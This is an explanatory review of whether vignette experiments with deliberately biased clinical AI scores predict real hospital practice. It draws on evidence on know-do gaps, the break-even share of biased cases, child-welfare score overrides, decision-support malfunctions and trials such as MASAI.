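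Some of the largest gaps between vignettes and practice were in tuberculosis care. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* describes two studies in which the same providers first saw a disguised standardized patient and some weeks later discussed a vignette of an identical case. Providers were more likely to order a chest X-ray or sputum test in the vignette than in the visit, by 47 percentage points in China and 62 in Delhi.

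Vignettes also predict an individual clinician's behavior poorly. In *The Agreement Between Virtual Patient and Unannounced Standardized Patient Assessments*, primary care providers in seven Chinese cities saw someone posing as a patient and, at least a week later, an on-screen patient with the same condition. On a scale where 1 means identical scores and 0 means no agreement, agreement across the 146 matched pairs was 0.37 for taking the history, 0.27 for the physical examination and −0.03 for ordering tests. A hospital therefore shouldn't use a doctor's answers to written cases to predict whether that doctor will follow a biased model.

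The Michigan participants were American hospital clinicians, so they are more like Peabody's physicians than like village practitioners in Bihar. The Bihar results are still relevant to any study whose main outcome is diagnosis. Practitioners there named a diagnosis in 99.1% of the diarrhoea interviews but in only 6.2% of the real consultations, which lasted 1.6 minutes on average. Clinicians will name a diagnosis when asked for one in a vignette, even if they would have gone straight to prescribing with a real patient.

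### Testing whether effects carry over

Testing an effect is harder, because researchers have to vary the same feature in hypothetical and real decisions and compare how much the decisions change in each case. Some Swiss municipalities happened to provide real decisions suited to such a test. Until 2003 they voted by secret ballot on individual immigrants' citizenship applications, and each voter received a leaflet describing the applicant's age, sex, education, origin, language skills and integration.

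Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, used the results of real ballots to estimate how much each characteristic of an applicant changed the share of votes against them. Origin had by far the largest effect. Applicants from Turkey and Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. In 2014, the researchers showed invented applicants to 1,979 citizens of the municipalities that had held the ballots.

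The table compares the survey designs with the ballots across 21 such effects. A "miss" is the difference between the survey's estimate and the real effect, in percentage points.

| Survey design | Average miss | Largest miss | Respondents who accepted every applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants side by side in a table | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Two applicants, each in a paragraph | 3 | 15 | 63% |
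| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| One applicant in a paragraph | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| Two in a table, respondent must pick one | 4 | 21 | Not possible |
| The same, with university students and staff | 7 | 28 | Not possible |

The best design implied that voters would reject about 21% of the real applicants, when they had rejected 37%. Yet its estimates of the effects, measured in percentage points (the first of the scales described earlier), were off by only 2 points on average. A design can therefore estimate effects accurately even when it gets the overall rate wrong.

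The average miss makes the surveys look more accurate than they were, because most of the 21 real effects were close to zero and a survey that detected nothing would still have been nearly right about those. The single-paragraph design, which looked most like the real leaflet, missed by only 4 points on average but found no statistically detectable effect of origin, the characteristic that mattered most.

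Hainmueller and colleagues think that attention explains much of this. Respondents who accept everyone without reading show no effect, so they pull every estimate toward zero. Respondents who saw two applicants at once spent about 60% more time on the task and were less likely to accept everyone.

Clinical vignettes usually present one patient at a time, the format that predicted the voters' behavior worst. But inattention could distort an experiment with AI advice in either direction. Hurried clinicians would make the biased model look less harmful than it is if they ignored its score, and more harmful if they copied it. Heatmaps take more effort to use than a score, so an experiment with hurried clinicians would probably understate what heatmaps can do.

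The students and staff did poorly, which is a reason for caution about Vicente and Matute's experiments on warnings, because they tested students and members of the public.

The Swiss test is also easier than the medical one in an important respect, because voters in the real ballots were already deciding from a short written description. The survey changed the stakes but left the information much the same, while moving from a vignette to a ward changes both. Yamamoto told MIT News that in the real world "there are components of decision-making that don't exist in surveys".

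Few medical studies have tested whether vignettes show the same effects as real practice, and the results are mixed. The vignettes in the 2000 Veterans Affairs study detected the expected differences in quality between sites and levels of training. In Bihar, practitioners who worked ten more hours a week asked the actor posing as a father 2 to 3 percentage points fewer of the essential questions. Those in public clinics asked 16 to 25 points fewer, although this estimate rests on only about seven people. Neither difference appeared in the vignette interviews. This suggests that vignettes can detect influences on what clinicians know and how they reason, but miss the influence of working conditions.

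### What a written case leaves out

The best-documented difference between vignettes and real practice is that vignettes leave out the work of gathering information. A clinician reading a vignette is given the history, examination findings and test results, but in a clinic she has them only if she asks or orders. In *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases*, providers in rural China who saw a disguised patient with diabetes covered about 5 of the 29 recommended questions and examinations. Missing information could make a biased model more harmful, because a doctor without the laboratory results has less evidence to weigh against a high pneumonia score. But a doctor in a clinic who doubts the score can look for more information.

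Patients in vignettes also cooperate perfectly. *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China* reports that interviewers told providers the hypothetical patient would answer any question and follow any instruction. Real patients forget, refuse X-rays or can't afford them. This difference probably explains part of the know-do gap in ordinary care, but not the gap measured with disguised patients, who follow a script.

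The evidence on workload comes from the Bihar figures on hours, which show an association but not causation. Clarke-Deelder and colleagues did not vary workload or motivation, but they also conclude that better care will require attention to both, since lack of knowledge explained at most 40% of the failures to follow guidelines.

Real consequences for a patient do not reliably make clinicians more careful. The Bihar practitioners gave worse treatment when they believed a child was really sick than when the child was imaginary. In the Swiss study, rejection rates in the survey and the ballots differed by 16 points, but the survey also took place more than ten years after the ballots, and respondents may have wanted to seem tolerant.

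*Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality* suggests that the gap between vignettes and practice may be a particular concern where practitioners work alone with little oversight. If so, the gap should be smaller in hospitals, where nurses, pharmacists and senior doctors may question an order, but this is only an inference so far.

None of these studies isolates the effect of interruptions, legal liability or follow-up over time. Moving from a vignette to a disguised patient changes many conditions at once, so researchers can't tell from the size of the gap which of them caused it. Studies in which the disguised patient visits only once also leave out follow-up, which could matter a great deal with a biased model. If the 82-year-old gets antibiotics and is no better after two days, her doctor has a new reason to doubt the diagnosis, but the vignette ends before then.

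### What this supports for a written case with an AI score

The evidence reasonably supports using vignettes to test whether a biased score pulls clinicians towards the wrong diagnosis, because the score affects how a clinician weighs the information in front of her, and vignettes seem able to detect that kind of influence. It also supports using them to compare clinicians who saw heatmaps with clinicians who did not, because most of the setting's artificial features apply equally to both groups.

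Vignette results do not support treating the accuracy figures as hospital error rates. Multiplying the 11.3-point loss in accuracy by a hospital's admissions would not give a sound estimate of how many patients a biased model would harm. Even if the effect carried over exactly to real patients, the estimate would depend on clinicians' real unaided accuracy and on the scale on which the effect holds, such as percentage points or odds.

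Researchers also haven't used actors to validate cases of acute respiratory failure. The Veterans Affairs study included COPD, but as a routine outpatient condition. An actor can describe breathlessness but can't fake low blood oxygen or a cloudy patch on an X-ray, so the Michigan cases can't be checked in the usual way. *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes* reports that earlier work had validated vignettes for diagnosis and prognosis but not for complex management. The treatment results in these experiments depend on combining antibiotics, diuretics and steroids, so they are a less well-supported guide to real practice than the diagnoses.

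Researchers could partly check how well vignettes predict clinical behavior without giving anyone a faulty model. A hospital could randomly show or hide an accurate model's output for real patients, then give the same clinicians vignettes with the same model. If the model improved diagnosis by a similar amount in both settings, researchers would have more reason to trust vignette results about biased models. The evidence would still be indirect, because clinicians who accept good advice equally often in both settings may be better at rejecting bad advice in one than in the other.

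## Would a biased model do the same harm in a hospital?

A biased model would probably lower average accuracy less in a hospital than it did in the Michigan experiment, because half of the experiment's AI-assisted vignettes contained a biased score. A real model's fault might affect only one patient in ten, or one in fifty. Those patients could still fare as badly as the ones in the vignettes, and the hospital might not notice for a long time.

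### The share of biased cases at which harm cancels benefit

Let *p* be the share of patients who get a biased score. For clinicians who saw scores alone, Jabbour and colleagues measured a gain of 2.9 percentage points with the standard model and a loss of 11.3 with the biased one. The average change in accuracy is therefore:

$$2.9(1-p) - 11.3p$$

This equals zero when *p* is 2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3), or about 20%. For clinicians who also saw heatmaps, the gain was 4.4 points and the loss 9.1, so the break-even *p* is 4.4 ÷ (4.4 + 9.1), or about 33%.

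| Share of patients with a biased score | Average change, scores only | Average change, with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +2.2 points | +3.7 points |
| 20% | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| 40% | −2.8 | −1.0 |
| 50% (as in the experiment) | −4.2 | −2.4 |

Both break-even figures are very uncertain. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives ranges of 6% to 35% without heatmaps and 17% to 48% with them, which overlap so much that the apparent advantage of heatmaps could be due to chance. The ranges are also slightly too narrow, because the gain and the loss share the same baseline, and a small error in it would shift the result a lot. If practice had raised clinicians' unaided accuracy from 73% to 74% by the time they reached the AI cases, the true gain without heatmaps would be 1.9 points, the true loss 12.3 points, and the break-even share 13%.

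The formula also assumes that clinicians respond to a biased score in the same way no matter how rare such scores are. That may be wrong in either direction. For example, a clinician who gets a biased score in every other case has many chances to notice the fault, while one who gets a biased score once a month has mostly seen the model be right and may trust it more.

The break-even share only describes the average patient. If 5% of patients get a biased score, accuracy rises 2.2 points overall but falls 11.3 points for the patients in that 5%. If they are all over 80, like the 82-year-old with the false pneumonia score, a report on overall accuracy would show an improvement while the hospital's care of its oldest patients got worse. In *Automation Bias and Assistive AI*, the editorial that JAMA published with the experiment, Khera, Simon and Ross (2023) write that deferring to a model may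 benefit patients where it performs well and harm them where it does not (quoted in AuntMinnie).

The Michigan team's later experiment, which used a model's own errors, allows a similar estimate for treatment decisions. About 21% of the scores were in the mostly wrong group, below the break-even share of about 29%, so the model would have helped slightly on average.

### Child-welfare staff who overrode wrong scores

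The best evidence that people can resist wrong scores at work comes from outside medicine. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave workers on its child abuse and neglect hotline a tool that scores the risk to the children in each report from 1 to 20. The worker decides whether the county should investigate. If the tool's score for the risk that a child will be removed from home is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

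Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the tool had calculated some scores from faulty data. Database queries had returned zeros for facts that were on record, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. The fault created a natural experiment. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with those they saw.

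Call workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could hear the caller's account and look up the family's records, so they had information that the faulty score did not reflect.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that doctors would override the Michigan age model. Most of the displayed scores were equal or very close to the correct ones, and in a later version of the paper, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) call the scores "misestimated" instead of "erroneous". Workers followed wrong scores less often than right ones, but that doesn't show that the wrong scores did no harm. The workers' overrides also corrected individual cases without fixing the fault in the system.

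The type of decision may matter too. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly found overreliance on algorithms in diagnostic tasks, where there is a correct answer to find, and reluctance to use them in predictions about what people will do. Identifying pneumonia is a diagnostic task, whereas a child-welfare score is a prediction.

People may also resist errors in one direction more than in the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too lenient for violent offences. All three biases planted in the Michigan experiment made scores too high, so the experiment could not reveal such a difference.

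### What happens when clinicians ignore the tool

A biased model does no harm if nobody consults it. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, researchers interviewed 15 clinicians at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One said they often disagreed with the hospital's sepsis alert and doubted it had ever led them to a new case.

However, ignoring a tool at random would not change the break-even share. If clinicians ignored half of all scores, the gain from good scores and the loss from biased ones would both halve, and the two would still cancel at about 20%. Ignoring the tool protects patients only if clinicians ignore the wrong scores more often than the right ones.

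In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range but paid attention to very high and very low ones. If doctors do the same, they will pay attention to the Michigan models' biased scores, which were always high, and disregard many of the moderate scores that an accurate model gives to uncertain cases.

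In the same transcripts, caseworkers who disagreed with a score justified their decision by pointing out that the algorithm gave too much weight to past records and particular risk factors. Unlike two thirds of the Michigan participants, they had some idea of what the algorithm relied on. But their justification may have been either the reason they disagreed or an excuse they came up with afterwards.

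### Can doctors learn a model's faults from their patients?

A doctor who uses a model for months can see what happens to her patients, while the Michigan participants never learned whether any answer was right. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who repeatedly saw an algorithm make the same mistake came to rely on it less. The harm from a biased model may therefore shrink with time.

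In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would learn in this way. They recruited practising doctors through an online survey platform and asked them to treat a fictitious disease with a fictitious drug. Each doctor saw 60 patients, one after another. An AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient had recovered.

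In both experiments, the patients' labels made no difference to their recovery. In the first, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each kind of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

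| | Label: highly sensitive | Label: low sensitivity | Correct rating for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients given the drug | 89.3% | 55.7% | – |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: patients given the drug | 78.3% | 36.8% | – |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

After 60 patients, the doctors still believed that the drug worked better in those the AI had labelled as highly sensitive. In the first experiment, they overrated the drug only in that group and judged its effect in the other patients almost exactly right. In the second, they thought a useless drug was moderately effective for everyone. Vinas and colleagues also measured how reliable the doctors in the first experiment thought the AI was, and found that this made no detectable difference to how often they gave the drug.

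Following the labels also deprived the doctors of the evidence they needed. In the first experiment, the average doctor treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, and the three or so left untreated were too few to estimate how many would have recovered without the drug. A doctor who gives antibiotics to every patient with a high pneumonia score has the same problem, because she never sees how those who don't have pneumonia would have done untreated.

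The doctors could still have compared the treated patients in the two groups, who recovered equally often (roughly 19 of 27 against 12 of 17). Apparently most did not, or gave the comparison little weight.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that trusting the labels may have been sensible. The doctors had no medical knowledge of the invented disease, no patient history and no hint that the AI was experimental, and their training encourages them to follow established classification systems. The researchers advise caution in applying the results to real decisions. A doctor assessing respiratory failure knows a great deal about pneumonia, which should help her doubt a bad score. But the experiment gave clear and immediate feedback after every patient. On a ward, the 82-year-old may receive antibiotics and diuretics together and improve, and her doctor will not know which drug helped.

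The 2025 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues offers only weak evidence that experience with decision-support tools protects clinicians from a model's errors. When the model was wrong, treatment accuracy fell by 12 points among clinicians new to these tools and by 9 points among experienced users, who were also older.

### Colleagues and further tests

On a ward, other staff are involved in the patient's care too. A radiologist may report a clear lung, or a pharmacist may question the antibiotic. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that people rely less blindly on automation when they have to answer to others for their decisions. A doctor who must defend a diagnosis on the morning round has to answer to others in this way.

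But a colleague is an independent check only if she has not seen the same score. If the pneumonia score appears in the patient's record, the nurse, the pharmacist and the senior doctor may all start from it, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The experiments with wrong medical advice mostly tested clinicians one at a time, so they don't show how many errors a team would catch.

Further tests can also correct a wrong diagnosis if someone orders them. In their simulation of Spanish family practice, Cusacovich and colleagues counted a consultation as a success if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's first three, because those three would guide the next tests. The Michigan survey was stricter in this respect, since participants had to answer from the information they were given.

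A biased score can also make a doctor less likely to order the test. A heart scan would reveal the 82-year-old's heart failure, but a doctor who already has an explanation for her breathlessness may see no need for it. Tests are most reliable as a safeguard when they are automatic. When a screening programme recalls a woman because of a suspicious mammogram, she gets further examinations before anyone treats her for cancer, whereas antibiotics for pneumonia often start within hours.

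### Time pressure and habit

Khera and colleagues warn that time pressure makes automation bias worse. Their warning has some support, since De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased overreliance on decision support.

Clinicians may have hurried through the vignettes. In their 2025 experiment, Jabbour and colleagues told participants that the survey would take about 20 minutes, which works out to little more than two minutes for each of the nine patients they had to diagnose and treat, although they could pause and return. A doctor admitting a real patient would usually spend longer, but with interruptions and other patients waiting. Jabbour and colleagues note that clinicians may also feel more pressure to be accurate with real patients, which could change how much they rely on the AI.

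An AI tool can also add to the time pressure. In the Spanish simulation, consultations took 10.7% longer when the assistant's suggestions were visible. The doctors worked from home, in a quiet room, so the delay had no consequences for them. In a full clinic, a doctor might make up the time by checking the suggestions less carefully.

Regular use of a model could do harm more slowly, by weakening the skill a doctor needs to notice its errors. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Before their clinics adopted AI detection for routine use, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found them in 22.4%. The study compared two periods without randomising anyone, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the difference. If the effect is real, a doctor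 who has relied on a pneumonia score for two years may be less able to read the X-ray alone when the score is wrong.

### Faults that nobody notices

Hospitals have long experience with software that gives wrong advice. Clinical decision support software prompts clinicians about individual patients, usually by following fixed rules rather than learning from data. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital. One alert reminded doctors to check thyroid function in patients taking the heart drug amiodarone. It stopped working when the drug's internal code changed in another system. Another alert, which prompted doctors to test children for lead, stopped after someone edited its rule by mistake.

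The team also surveyed the chief medical information officers of other organisations, and 27 of the 29 who answered had experienced a malfunction. According to Healthcare IT News' *Clinical decision support malfunctions are widespread and persistent, AMIA says*, 62% of respondents blamed upgrades to their record software, and 62% blamed changes to codes or data fields. The survey was too small to establish how common the faults are, and the officers could report only faults that someone had found.

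Wright and colleagues concluded that malfunctions often last a long time and that missing alerts are particularly hard to detect. A doctor who might complain about an absurd alert has nothing to react to when no alert appears. A model that misses pneumonia in one group of patients could therefore stay in use at a hospital longer than the Michigan age model, which raises a false alarm that somebody may question.

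Hospitals depend heavily on staff to report these problems. In *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, a study of an Australian health district, informatics staff said such errors were difficult to find without clinicians' input. But an individual clinician will struggle to recognise a systematic bias because she sees few of the affected patients. Suppose a model gives a high pneumonia score to every patient over 80 with respiratory failure, and a doctor treats two such patients a month, half of whom have pneumonia. After six months she has seen 12 high scores, six of them correct, which could easily look like the output of an ordinary, imperfect model. The hospital's database, with several hundred such patients, would show that all of them got high scores.

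The same fault can also recur in many places. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found similar patterns of malfunction across organisations and record systems. A purchased model repeats a fault more directly, because every hospital that buys it installs the same one. A vendor's model can therefore disadvantage older patients in all of those hospitals, whereas one doctor's blind spot affects only her own patients.

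Sánchez gives the cautionary example of a sepsis model already in clinical use that scored an AUROC of only 0.63, not far above guessing, when independent researchers tested it. Routine use had not revealed the problem. Clinicians may have been ignoring the alerts, in which case the poor model did little harm, but nobody could tell that from its continued use.

### What trials with real patients have measured

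Early results do not always hold in routine practice, as the history of computer-aided mammography shows. Early studies suggested that software that marked suspicious areas helped radiologists find more cancers. American clinics adopted it widely in the 2000s, but large comparisons in routine screening later found little or no improvement in accuracy. One likely reason is that the software marked so many harmless areas that radiologists learned to dismiss its marks.

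Newer software has done better. In the MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard method of having two radiologists read each image.

| Outcome | With AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
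| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. These outcomes include the effects of the AI's mistakes. If radiologists had followed many false alarms, specificity would have fallen, and if they had followed many false all-clears, more cancers would have appeared between screening rounds. The trial is therefore good evidence that the AI's wrong advice did not do more harm than its right advice did good in this programme.

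MASAI does not show how radiologists responded to wrong advice. They might have rejected most of it, or followed most of it and gained more from the correct advice. The difference matters to a hospital considering another model that makes more errors or whose errors are concentrated in one group. In terms of the break-even calculation, MASAI measured the average effect at one share of wrong advice, not the gain from correct advice and the loss from wrong advice separately.

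The colonoscopy trials have the same limitation. In one, with 685 patients, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they didn't. In another, with 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. An endoscopist can immediately inspect the spot the software marks and dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds, but most diagnoses are harder to verify.

Real patients have also benefited from a hospital warning system. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* covers 9,938 patients at one American academic hospital in 2021 and 2022. The system was associated with a 10.4-point lower risk (interval 0.8 to 20.1) that a patient would need an emergency team, move to intensive care or suffer a cardiac arrest. The analysis used a regression discontinuity design, comparing patients who scored just above the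 alert threshold with those just below it. According to The Hospitalist, deaths did not fall, and the result reflects both the alert and a new routine in which nurses and physicians responded jointly, so the model's own contribution is unknown.

Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 for studies that compared clinicians with and without AI. The evidence of benefit in his review comes largely from randomised trials with patients, but the evidence on wrong suggestions comes from reading experiments and written cases, such as the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues and the Pakistani trial of ChatGPT. None of the patient trials he describes reports how clinicians responded to wrong advice. He selected studies for relevance and did not try to include them all, so a field trial that measured this may exist outside his review.

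### Why nobody can run the Michigan experiment on patients

Researchers may randomise patients only when they are unsure which treatment is better. They cannot be unsure about a deliberately biased model, because its designers made it worse for a known group. If the Michigan results carried over exactly, a trial that used the biased model on 300 patients would cause about 100 additional wrong diagnoses.

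Consent would not solve the problem, because clinicians who knew the model was biased would no longer respond to it naturally, and few patients would agree to let a doctor use a tool that researchers expected to be misleading. Jabbour and colleagues, who call for studies in real clinical settings, note that even a trial of an ordinary model carries some danger.

Several study designs come closer to practice than vignettes do without exposing patients to a planted error. One is simulation, which adds the physical setting and other people, as in the eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues. That team first tested its cases on other doctors, who agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe ratings. Researchers can plant any error in a simulation and add interruptions, but the physicians know that no patient is at risk, and a session of an hour or two is too short to show the effects of habit.

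In a silent trial, the model runs on real patients while clinicians work without seeing its output. Researchers later compare its predictions with the final diagnoses, group by group. This would have exposed the age bias before any doctor saw the model's output. It also measures the share of patients whose scores are wrong, which is the number missing from the break-even calculation. It can't measure how clinicians would react. The Spanish simulation combined the two ideas by running its assistant unseen in some consultations.

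Planted test cases would measure how clinicians respond to a biased model during ordinary work. Airport security already uses this method. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the operator spots them. A hospital could add old X-rays with known diagnoses and deliberately wrong scores to a radiologist's daily list, then reveal each one before anyone acted on the report. Staff would agree to this in advance without knowing which cases were tests. The method suits radiology and pathology, where the reader rarely meets the patient, but it would not work at the bedside, where a doctor would notice that the patient did not exist. Reading test cases also takes time away from real patients.

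In a staged rollout, wards or hospitals start using a model that everyone expects to help. They start in a random order, and researchers compare those that have the model with those still waiting. Sánchez describes a trial of this kind in stroke care. The model will make some errors, and researchers can compare what doctors did in those cases with and without its advice.

The main obstacle to a hospital trial is the number of patients it would need. Suppose that, among patients the model scores wrongly, doctors diagnose 62% correctly without the model and 52% when they see its score. That is about the loss the Michigan team measured with a model's natural errors. Researchers would need roughly 380 wrongly scored patients in each group to detect the difference reliably. If the model is wrong about one patient in five, they would need about 1,900 patients per group, and if it is wrong about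 one in 50, about 19,000. Variation between wards would push these numbers higher. MASAI shows that trials of this size are possible, but researchers would also have to establish the correct diagnosis for every patient, which in respiratory failure takes several physicians and a full review of the records.

The threshold comparison from the deterioration study could be a cheaper option for models that trigger an alert. Patients just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike, apart from the alert. If doctors gave unnecessary antibiotics more often to those just above it, the alert would be the likely cause. This would measure only the response to borderline false alarms, but the age model's false alarms were not borderline.
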